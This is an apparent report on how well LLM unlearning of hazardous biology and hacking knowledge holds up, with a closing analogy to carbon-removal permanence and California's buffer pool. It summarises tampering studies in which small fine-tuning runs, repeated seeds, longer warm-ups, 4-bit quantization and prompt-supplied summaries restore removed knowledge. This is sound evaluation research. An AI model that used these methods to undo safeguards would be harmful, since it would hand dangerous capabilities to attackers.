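Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared unlearning methods under the same conditions. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model for each method, and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by altering its internal states, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning attacks were very small, each using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

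The table shows the best version from each method. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology, and the last gives a score for the model's conversation quality.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
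| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

A buyer who looked only at the first column would conclude that all eight methods had worked. Prompt attacks would raise a few doubts, since they brought one model's score up to 39%. Tampering restored at least 31 percentage points for seven of the eight methods, and it restored all of the lost score for "erasure of language memory". For six of the eight, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues did not separate the facts as Deeb and Roger did, so some of the recovery could be new learning. But so little training can hardly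 teach a model enough biology for a broad exam, so most of the regained score very probably came from knowledge still in the weights.

TAR is one of several methods designed to resist relearning, and relearning recovered only eight points against it. However, the resulting model's output was often not fluent, so the model would be of little use.

The results also matter for hosted models, which attackers can normally reach only through prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two deliberate fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When AISI contributed prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 models. Che and colleagues compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for loads well above those it will carry. A tester could use fine-tuning to estimate what prompts that nobody has yet invented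 might extract.

All 65 models derive from one fairly small model, and the methods date from early 2025 or before. Later work has not overturned the general picture. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that earlier attack research concluded existing unlearning is about as easy to undo as refusal training. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi wrote in *DETER* that unlearning after the main training "can be rapidly undone". Casper and colleagues suggest that methods of this type may face fundamental limits on how deeply they can remove some kinds of knowledge, but nobody has proved this.

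Testing has improved. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) extends WMDP with deliberate attempts to extract the unlearned answers and with expert-level but harmless questions close to the hazardous subject, which would expose the kind of damage that RMU did to virology. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 unlearning measures on 150 unlearned models to see which remain reliable after compression or relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a new defence and evaluates it with Deeb and Roger's test.

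*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on how many attacks and configurations the tester tries. The researchers ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with up to 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use. At least one attack succeeded on every model, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TamperBench measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so it provides no direct evidence about unlearned knowledge. But a seller shows very little by reporting that one attack in one configuration failed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often claimed that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of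 training steps, while outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

### Return by accident

In all these tests, somebody was trying to recover the knowledge. Hossain and colleagues distinguish such malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for an ordinary purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. For unlearning, the best-documented example of accidental tampering is quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. People routinely quantize large models to fit them in the memory of a modest computer.

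In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels using methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, these models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Compressing them to 4 bits per weight raised that to 83%, without any further training or access to the missing text.

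The explanation is rounding. A simple form of quantization replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) ÷ 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits per weight, and Δ is the gap between neighbouring values that a compressed weight can take. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200. With N = 4, Δ is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0, and the compressed weight is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. With N = 8, Δ is only about 1.6. The two values round to 3.1 and 4.7, so the change survives. This agrees with the experiments, in which 8-bit compression made little difference.

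Developers keep the changes from unlearning small to protect the model's other knowledge, but rounding wipes out small changes. Zhang and colleagues also tried training backwards on the unwanted text without protecting other knowledge. The unlearning survived 4-bit compression, but the model scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

One test measured how closely a model could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 99.8, and one unlearned model scored 13.0. Compression raised the unlearned model's score to 75.6, close to the compressed original's 85.3. A reference model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6 after compression, which shows that compression does not create knowledge.

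The exact figures may not carry over to weapons knowledge, because these tests used novels and news, and some of the models had learned the text by fine-tuning. The problem is also at least partly fixable. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to a few selected parts of the model, which kept the score in the example above at 16.4 after compression, but the model then lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights whose nearby values also keep the knowledge suppressed, so that rounding the weights does not restore it.

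*KUDA* (2026), which introduces another new method, reports that models that had unlearned WMDP material showed no consistent recovery even at 4 bits. The evidence for *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) is weaker because it comes from 8-bit compression, which had done little harm to the older methods either. When the researchers compressed the finished model to 8 bits, its WMDP score rose only from 24.4% to 25.4%.

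A buyer can't assume that an unlearning method with excellent scores will survive compression. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods on invented author biographies, and the one that forgot best at full precision was the most fragile when the model was compressed to 4 bits. The compressed models performed about as well as before on everything else, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to notice the change.

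Harmless fine-tuning can also bring back unlearned knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that training a model for an unrelated task can inadvertently undo unlearning, and *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes language models that recovered forgotten answers after training on data that contained none of them.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) investigated why unlearned knowledge comes back, using networks small enough for researchers to read how each one encodes a concept. The researchers erased a concept, trained the network on unrelated ones and compared the two sets of changes to the weights. The changes from the unrelated training were almost exactly opposite to those from the erasure, whereas random changes would have pointed in many directions. This is probably because the erased concept shared weights with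 the others, so training that improved the others also repaired the damage to it. The same explanation may not cover everything that happens in language models, which are vastly larger. But their weights also serve many subjects at once, and RMU in particular works by disturbing internal states that the model also needs for ordinary biology.

The model in the invented $10 million contract could therefore regain the removed knowledge without any attacker. Within weeks of release, hobbyists would probably publish 4-bit copies of the open-weight model, and a hospital might fine-tune another copy to summarise patient notes. Some of those copies could contain the virology that the buyer paid to remove, and neither the hobbyists nor the hospital would have any reason to test for it. An attacker could then download a restored model without knowing how to restore one. Whether the seller should be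 held responsible for such copies depends partly on whether the knowledge ever left the weights, which a test like Deeb and Roger's can help establish before delivery.

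## Methods designed to make removal last

The unlearning methods that tampering easily undid were mostly short rounds of fine-tuning on a finished model. Researchers have also tried methods that aim to leave nothing to recover, or at least to make recovery slow. A developer can apply two of them, distillation and training against simulated attacks, to an existing model. Two others change the original training, either by filtering the data or by confining hazardous knowledge to weights that the developer later deletes. A buyer who wants either of these must sign the contract before training starts or pay for a new training run.

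### Training against simulated attacks

In Che and colleagues' tampering tests, only tamper attack resistance (TAR) held up fairly well, though it left the model barely usable. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has the weights but won't spend a large share of what the original training cost, since anyone willing to spend that much could train a new model instead.

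The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal states for hazardous text much as RMU does. Then come 750 rounds of further training. In each round, the developer

1. copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would
2. measures how well the attacked copy now predicts hazardous text
3. adjusts the original model, not the copy, so that the same attack would work less well next time.

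The quantity that this training minimises is

L = λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the unattacked model still does well on ordinary text. The two λs set how much each term counts. Unlike RMU's formula, which measures only the model the developer will release, TAR's first term measures what an attacker could turn that model into.

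The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but it rose sharply for a few steps and then fell back. They had more success maximizing the attacked copy's uncertainty, so that it spread its predictions over many different words.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology, which ran for 500 steps by default. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology, a test of hazardous knowledge. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% after the attacks. With RMU, another unlearning method, the score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over separate tests for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It was less reliable against parameter-efficient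 fine-tuning, a popular technique that needs less compute because it trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

An average over 26 attacks is the wrong figure for a buyer, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The average is still a reasonable way to compare methods.

### How small changes in the test reverse the verdict

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on TAR, using its developers' own code and published model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt with each attack raised the score above 60%, close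 to its level before unlearning. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but came from attempts that happened to go badly for the attacker.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 20%. A seller who tries the attack once will probably see it fail and can honestly report that. An attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and an 89% chance in ten.

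Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks had failed. TAR makes the first few steps of fine-tuning very unstable, which damages the attacker's copy before it can learn anything. The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which the steps start tiny and gradually get bigger. One of the original attacks had a warm-up of 30 steps. When Qi and colleagues extended it to 100 and made the steps shrink again afterwards, the attack became much more consistent. It improved further when they replaced the TAR developers' fine-tuning program with a widely used one from the company Hugging Face. With these settings, they could largely restore the score even by fine-tuning on harmless biology texts whose content the model was meant to retain.

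The form of the questions also affected the results. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on bare exam questions, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies. TAR's developers then released a second version with cleaner training data, which did not have this weakness. However, it often responded with nonsense to questions like "What is microbiology?", and its accuracy on maths word problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a buyer who relied on that exam would have missed most of the damage.

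According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites Qi and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Che and colleagues' good result for TAR came from attacks of at most 16 steps. These findings are compatible because each describes a different attack budget.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives or longer attacks. A comparable certificate for unlearning would have to list the fine-tuning software, the range of settings, the number of repeats, the compute and the data.

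Later defences include AntiDote, which also uses adversarial training. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that the weakness persists. Another 2026 paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, argues that even a perfect defence against fine-tuning would be incomplete, because people who run a model on their own computers can instead manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

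### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that knowledge suppressed in the teacher may not pass to the student.

Researchers began by testing the limits of ordinary unlearning on a small model that had learned English and Korean. They fine-tuned it until its outputs in both languages almost perfectly matched those of a reference model that had learned only English. Judging by the outputs, the unlearning appeared complete. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the reference model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference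 model did. The two imitators differed in their starting weights, and the bilingual model's still held traces of Korean.

A developer who wants to clean an existing model has no reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the Korean with ordinary unlearning and used the unlearned model as the teacher for a student that started from random weights. The student learned English but not Korean, because only English appeared in the teacher's outputs. It resisted relearning far better than its teacher, and in some tests nearly as well as a reference model. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

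Training a student from scratch costs about as much as retraining. To save compute, Lee and colleagues devised UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

θ_unlearned is the teacher's weights, N is a set of random weights, and β sets their size. α sets the amount of damage, from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for a completely fresh start. Distillation then repairs the student's useful abilities. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair, so a developer can choose how much durability to pay for. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

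These results come from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. In the language tests, the attacks lasted 500 steps and used about 8 million Korean tokens (words or pieces of words). Lee and colleagues tried ten step sizes and reported the attacker's best result at each point, which is the right approach for a buyer.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They may be right, but UNDO with more distillation hasn't been shown to work on this kind of knowledge. Resistance to relearning also depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic tests, a teacher unlearned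 with RMU got only 62% of the addition and subtraction right, compared with 80% for one unlearned with a better method, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Unlearning the teacher first adds little to the cost if the developer already plans to distil a smaller model. Removal could be much more expensive if the buyer wants it from the flagship model itself. For example, if the original training had used a hypothetical $50 million of computing, UNDO at full strength would cost $30–40 million, three to four times the $10 million contract price.

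### Leaving the hazardous data out

A developer who filters hazardous documents out of the training data doesn't need to unlearn them later, because the model is never trained on them. If the filter works well, the model is close to a reference model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test how well such models resist tampering.

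The filter begins with a list of keywords taken from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, which make up over 90% of the data, go straight into training. The strong version of the filter discards all the others. A weaker version, used only in the last phase of training, checks them with a small language model trained to recognise hazardous text and keeps about half. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training and did not visibly reduce abilities outside biology.

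The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a test relevant to accidental tampering, did not raise their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles internal states. This evidence suggests that the hospital in the earlier example could safely have fine-tuned a filtered model on its patient notes.

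O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test, WMDP biology. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score about 25%. A model can pick up tricks like this, so a score well above 25% doesn't prove that it has the knowledge, and a seller who really removed the knowledge could still fail the buyer's test. To reduce the problem, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model could not see the options.

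The main limit of filtering is that users can supply the missing information themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues put summaries of biology papers in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about them well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with summaries in the prompt, they defeated every defence they had, including filtering with circuit breaking. They point out that a person who can find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it. That argument seems more convincing for a single fact in a summary than for a long procedure that the reader has to understand and adapt.

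It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP biology, so even that model had learned fairly little of the subject. A stronger model may infer more of what the filter removed. Training the filtered models on false biology as well, to make them more durable, brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores.

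The attack was also cheap. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that it cost about $200, at roughly $6 an hour for each chip. The researchers tried nothing more expensive, so the models might withstand more, but a buyer paying millions would want to know whether they withstand a $20,000 attack.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

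A filter's usefulness depends on how accurately it identifies hazardous text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter filter lets less hazardous text through but discards more useful science.

Shilov and colleagues propose Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which tolerates some of these errors. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In one experiment this was about 3% of the layer. The training program then treats each text according to its label:

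- Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled or doubtful text changes all the weights in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates failures to label hazardous text because the reserved weights already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled hazardous text mostly changed those weights too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from documents that a filter would have missed.

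In the main test, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Training with SGTM required about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

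Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology until they performed as well on it as a model with no removal. This took 13 million tokens for RMU, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million for both the strict filter and SGTM. SGTM therefore withstood seven times as much fine-tuning as RMU, but no more than strict filtering. Its advantage over the strict filter is that it leaves the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

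Model size is again the largest uncertainty. As the test models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled text's influence leaked into the weights meant to be kept. This trend is encouraging, but commercial models are thousands of times larger. Removing all biology knowledge may also be easier than separating weapons knowledge from the biology related to it.

SGTM creates a contractual problem that filtering avoids. Until the developer deletes the reserved weights, it has a complete model with the hazardous knowledge, and it may want to keep a copy for approved researchers. Anyone who obtained the reserved weights could put them back into the released model and restore the knowledge without training. The contract would have to specify whether the developer must destroy the reserved weights.

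### A commercial case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

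Without the cuts, the new training would thus have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts prevented less than 10 points of that rise. The rest probably came from general programming ability, since a model that gets better at finding and fixing flaws also gets better at exploiting them. This is another case of the derived knowledge problem, which is likely to be worse for hacking than for biology.

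The case is not a fair test of filtering as O'Brien and colleagues practised it. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also notes that the two share a base. Moonshot could therefore filter only the additional training data, and the model still had whatever the base had already learned about hacking from its original data.

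The case also shows why a buyer should look at rival models before agreeing on a price. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on the same test. If that was the best open alternative, an uncut K3.1 Pro would have given attackers an extra 4.8 points, not 9.5. Moonshot said it made the cuts to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by that measure the cuts had an effect. But a buyer who paid for the full 9.5 points would have paid about twice as much as it should have.

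### Comparing the budgets

These results can't be used to rank the methods, partly because the size of a "step" varies between studies. One step used about 33,000 tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack and about 16,000 in Lee and colleagues' language attack. Total token counts are also hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used nearly 40 times as many tokens, but their model had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion for Lee and colleagues' model. As a share of the original training, Lee and colleagues' attack was about seven times as large.

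The standards of success also differ. Shilov and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the knowledge completely, which was 92 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, with the knowledge still largely missing. The researchers also removed quite different knowledge, from answers to questions about pathogens to all of biology or the Korean language.

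The cost of an attack on a much larger model is mostly guesswork. The compute needed to fine-tune on each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the $200 attack would cost about $12,000 on a model with 400 billion parameters if it needed the same number of tokens. A larger model might need far fewer tokens because it learns faster, or it might need more. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of tokens changes with model size.

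| Method | Largest budget withstood | Model size in that test | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 500 steps in most of the developers' own attacks; repeated attacks of 1,000 steps broke it | 8 billion parameters | 750 rounds of extra training, about 11 points of general knowledge and most of the model's maths ability |
| Distillation after unlearning (UNDO) | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens; less clear results on hazardous knowledge | 0.1 billion | 60–80% of the compute for full retraining |
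| Filtering the training data | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens; failed when the attacker also put the information in the prompt | 6.9 billion | Under 1% of training compute, or a whole new training run if the model already exists |
| Confinement to removable weights (SGTM) | Just under 92 million tokens, the point of full recovery | 0.25 billion | About 6% more training compute, or a whole new training run if the model already exists |

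## How carbon removal defines permanence and handles reversal

None of the durable unlearning methods comes with proof that the knowledge will stay out, so a buyer needs terms for what happens if it returns. Carbon markets have been developing such terms since the 2000s. Each carbon credit certifies that a project has removed one metric ton of carbon dioxide from the air or kept it from getting there. A company usually buys a credit to offset a ton of its own emissions. A reversal occurs if the project later releases the carbon.

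Streck, Minoli and colleagues write in *Considering durability in carbon dioxide removal strategies for climate change mitigation* that durability depends on how long the storage lasts and on the risk of reversal. Market rules have to address both, and researchers still disagree about how long storage needs to last.

### Why a stored ton may not cancel an emitted one

Carbon dioxide from burning coal or oil warms the planet for thousands of years. A forest that holds the same amount of carbon can balance the emission while it stands, but it may burn after a few decades, and nearly all the warming it had delayed would then occur.

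Hausfather (2024), in *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for stabilizing temperatures*, describes climate simulations run with Cyril Brunner and Reto Knutti. They simulated emitting a billion tons of carbon dioxide while removing another billion, then tracked the temperature for 500 years. Only permanent removal cancelled the warming for the whole period. In their "100-year" case, carbon stays in storage for 100 years on average but leaks continuously, so about 37% is left after one century and less than 1% after five. Even a "1,000-year" store loses about 39% over the 500 years. The warming from the emission hardly faded in that time, so temporary storage cannot simply offset it until the climate recovers.

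They also simulated a world that has cut most of its emissions but still releases 6 billion tons a year from activities that are too difficult or expensive to clean up. If permanent removals balance these emissions, warming is about 1.8°C in 2500. If the removals last only 100 years, it reaches about 2.6°C, because old stores keep leaking while new emissions continue. Hausfather concludes that only storage lasting more than 1,000 years can credibly neutralise fossil emissions. Carbon Market Watch's *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023), a report from a campaign group, calls storage temporary unless it lasts many thousands of years.

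Hausfather still sees a use for forests and soils. They can balance emissions from clearing land, and they can lower the peak temperature.

### What temporary storage is worth

Some economists agree that temporary storage is worth less than permanent storage, but they argue that its value can be calculated. In Groom and Venmans (2023), in *The social value of offsets*, a temporary removal is treated as two events: a permanent removal today and a new emission when the storage ends. In yearly steps, its value is

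V = SCC₀ − SCC_τ ÷ (1 + r)^τ

SCC is the social cost of carbon, the total damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide causes from the moment of its release. SCC₀ is that cost today, and SCC_τ is the cost τ years from now, when the carbon escapes. The discount rate r sets how much less a dollar of damage counts in the future than today.

In an invented example, the social cost of emitting a ton is $100 today and rises by 2% a year, reaching $269 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3%, that $269 is equivalent to $61 today. Storing a ton for 50 years is therefore worth $100 − $61 = $39, and a buyer would need about 2.6 such tons to match one permanent ton. If the project also has a 1.4% chance of failing each year, and so roughly even odds of surviving 50 years, the value falls to just under $30 and the buyer needs about 3.5 tons.

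The published estimates are similar. The 2023 paper estimates that two to three tons stored for 50 years are worth one ton removed permanently. *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (Groom and Venmans, 2024) values 50 years of storage at 44% of a permanent removal if there is no risk of failure, and at 31% if the yearly risk is 1.4%.

The value of delaying an emission would be zero if the social cost of carbon rose as fast as the discount rate. Groom and Venmans argue that it must rise more slowly. A ton emitted next year causes nearly the same damage as a ton emitted now, but it causes none this year, so delay always prevents some harm.

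But many governments, including those of France and Britain, set their carbon price by finding the cheapest way to reach a target, such as net zero emissions by 2050, rather than by adding up damages. In the cheapest plan, the carbon price rises at the discount rate, and storing a ton of carbon that escapes before the deadline contributes nothing to the target. Groom and Venmans reply that this method leaves out the damage done before the target is met. Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023), in *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, compare the method to a health policy that aims for a life expectancy of 100 among people born after 2050. Treatments that prolong lives today would not count toward that target, even though they benefit patients.

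The value of temporary storage depends heavily on the discount rate. If the rate in the invented example were 2.2% instead of 3%, and the social cost still rose by 2% a year, 50 years of storage would be worth $9. Balmford and colleagues acknowledge that their results are much less favourable at rates below 2%. Somebody who cares about people in 2400 almost as much as people today will therefore reach a conclusion close to Hausfather's, even using the economists' formula.

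Recent climate modelling supports part of each side's case. In *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, Dickau and Matthews (2026) ran 48 simulations in which storage began early this century and all the carbon had returned to the atmosphere by 2100. The cooling had nearly disappeared by then. But because the oceans respond slowly, the benefits for sea level and ocean temperature were still about half their maximum in 2300. Temporary storage lowered the peak temperature only in scenarios where the world eventually removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. In the others, it delayed the warming. Permanent removal of the same amount had significantly greater benefits, so a seller who describes temporary storage as permanent overstates its benefit.

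### Counting ton-years

Ton-year accounting, an older way to compare temporary and permanent storage, multiplies the amount stored by the storage time. Ten tons stored for five years make 50 ton-years. In its simplest form, the method treats 100 years as permanent, so a ton stored for 50 years counts as half a permanent ton.

Other versions account for the oceans and plants that absorb part of every emission. A ton of carbon dioxide released today adds up to about 52 ton-years in the air over the next century, instead of the 100 it would if none were absorbed. Researchers have used this figure in different ways, and Groom and Venmans (2024) compare the results for a project that lasts 50 years.

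| How the method values 50 years of storage | Share of a permanent ton |
|---|---|
| Divides the 50 years by 100 | 50% |
| Delays the emission by 50 years and counts the ton-years that fall outside the 100-year window | 42% |
| Counts the ton-years that an emission would have caused in its first 50 years | 58% |
| Divides the 50 years by the 52 ton-years of an emission | Over 90% |
| Compares the climate damage avoided, as Groom and Venmans propose | 44% |

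The highest share is more than twice the lowest, although every row describes the same project. The four ton-year methods also leave out everything that happens after year 100. Groom and Venmans add that these methods often give the same weight to storage in the second half of the century as in the first, even though investors have to pay for capital and would rather see results early.

Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, object to using any exchange rate between the two. Long-term warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, and a delayed emission adds to that total like any other. Suppose a company emits one ton and pays to store 100 tons for one year. Under the simplest ton-year rule, it has fully offset its emission. But after that year, the 100 tons return to the air, and the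 company's own ton is still there.

Brander and Broekhoff recommend that companies report emissions and removals without discounting and describe the benefits of temporary storage separately. This is compatible with much of the economists' argument, because temporary storage can be worth paying for even if it does not entitle the buyer to claim that an emission never happened.

### California's hundred years

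A programme can also avoid an exchange rate by choosing a period, treating storage that lasts that long as permanent, and insuring against failures within it. The best-documented example is California's forest programme, which is part of the state's system of tradable pollution permits. Forest owners across most of the United States can earn one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide that their trees store beyond what is normal for similar forests in the region. Polluters may use credits to cover a small part of their emissions, up to 6% from 2026 through 2030.

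California law says that offsets must be permanent but does not define the word. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the state's offset programme, interprets it as 100 years. *California's Compliance Offset Program* (California Air Resources Board, 2021) explains that projects must monitor, report and verify their carbon for at least 100 years after they receive credits. They report every year, and independent inspectors check the results periodically.

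Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, knew of no programme that required a longer commitment. Private programmes typically require 20 to 40 years, and in extreme cases they have credited owners for postponing a harvest by one year.

A century is short compared with how long fossil carbon warms the planet, but it is very long for a contract, and most forests will change hands in that time. A few owners have attached the restrictions to the land, which binds anyone who buys it. Most projects depend instead on an agreement between the owner and the Board, and an owner who goes bankrupt can escape the obligation. Badgley and colleagues point out that a polluter in California's permit system had already shed its emissions liability through bankruptcy.

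In May 2026, the Board approved amendments to make the obligation harder to lose when land with a forest project is sold. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, they aim to ensure that anyone who acquires such land knows about the programme's requirements and accepts them. Sellers must disclose how many credits the project has received and how long the carbon must stay in place. In its *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments* (2026), the Board asked for the amendments to take effect on September 1, 2026.

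### How a buffer pool pays for losses

Monitoring can detect a loss but not compensate for it, so California uses a buffer pool, a shared reserve of credits that members cannot sell. Each project contributes a percentage of its credits based on its risk scores.

| Risk | Share of the project's credits |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% |
| Disease and insects | 3% |
| Other natural catastrophes, such as storms and floods | 3% |
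| Financial and management problems, such as bankruptcy or excessive logging | 1–9% |

The Board says the total is typically 17–19%. Suppose a forest earns a million credits. At 18%, 180,000 go into the pool and the owner can sell the other 820,000. If a fire later releases 300,000 tons, the owner has to notify the Board within 30 days of identifying the possible loss and submit an independently verified estimate within 23 months. The Board then cancels 300,000 credits from the pool, including at least 120,000 that came from other projects. The credits the owner sold remain valid, so the polluters who bought them do not have to do anything.

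The Board had applied this process to two fires by October 2021. After a 2015 fire at Trinity Timberlands in northern California, it cancelled 847,895 credits, as many as the project had ever received, and the project ended. A 2018 fire at Eddie Ranch removed another 276,867 credits from the pool.

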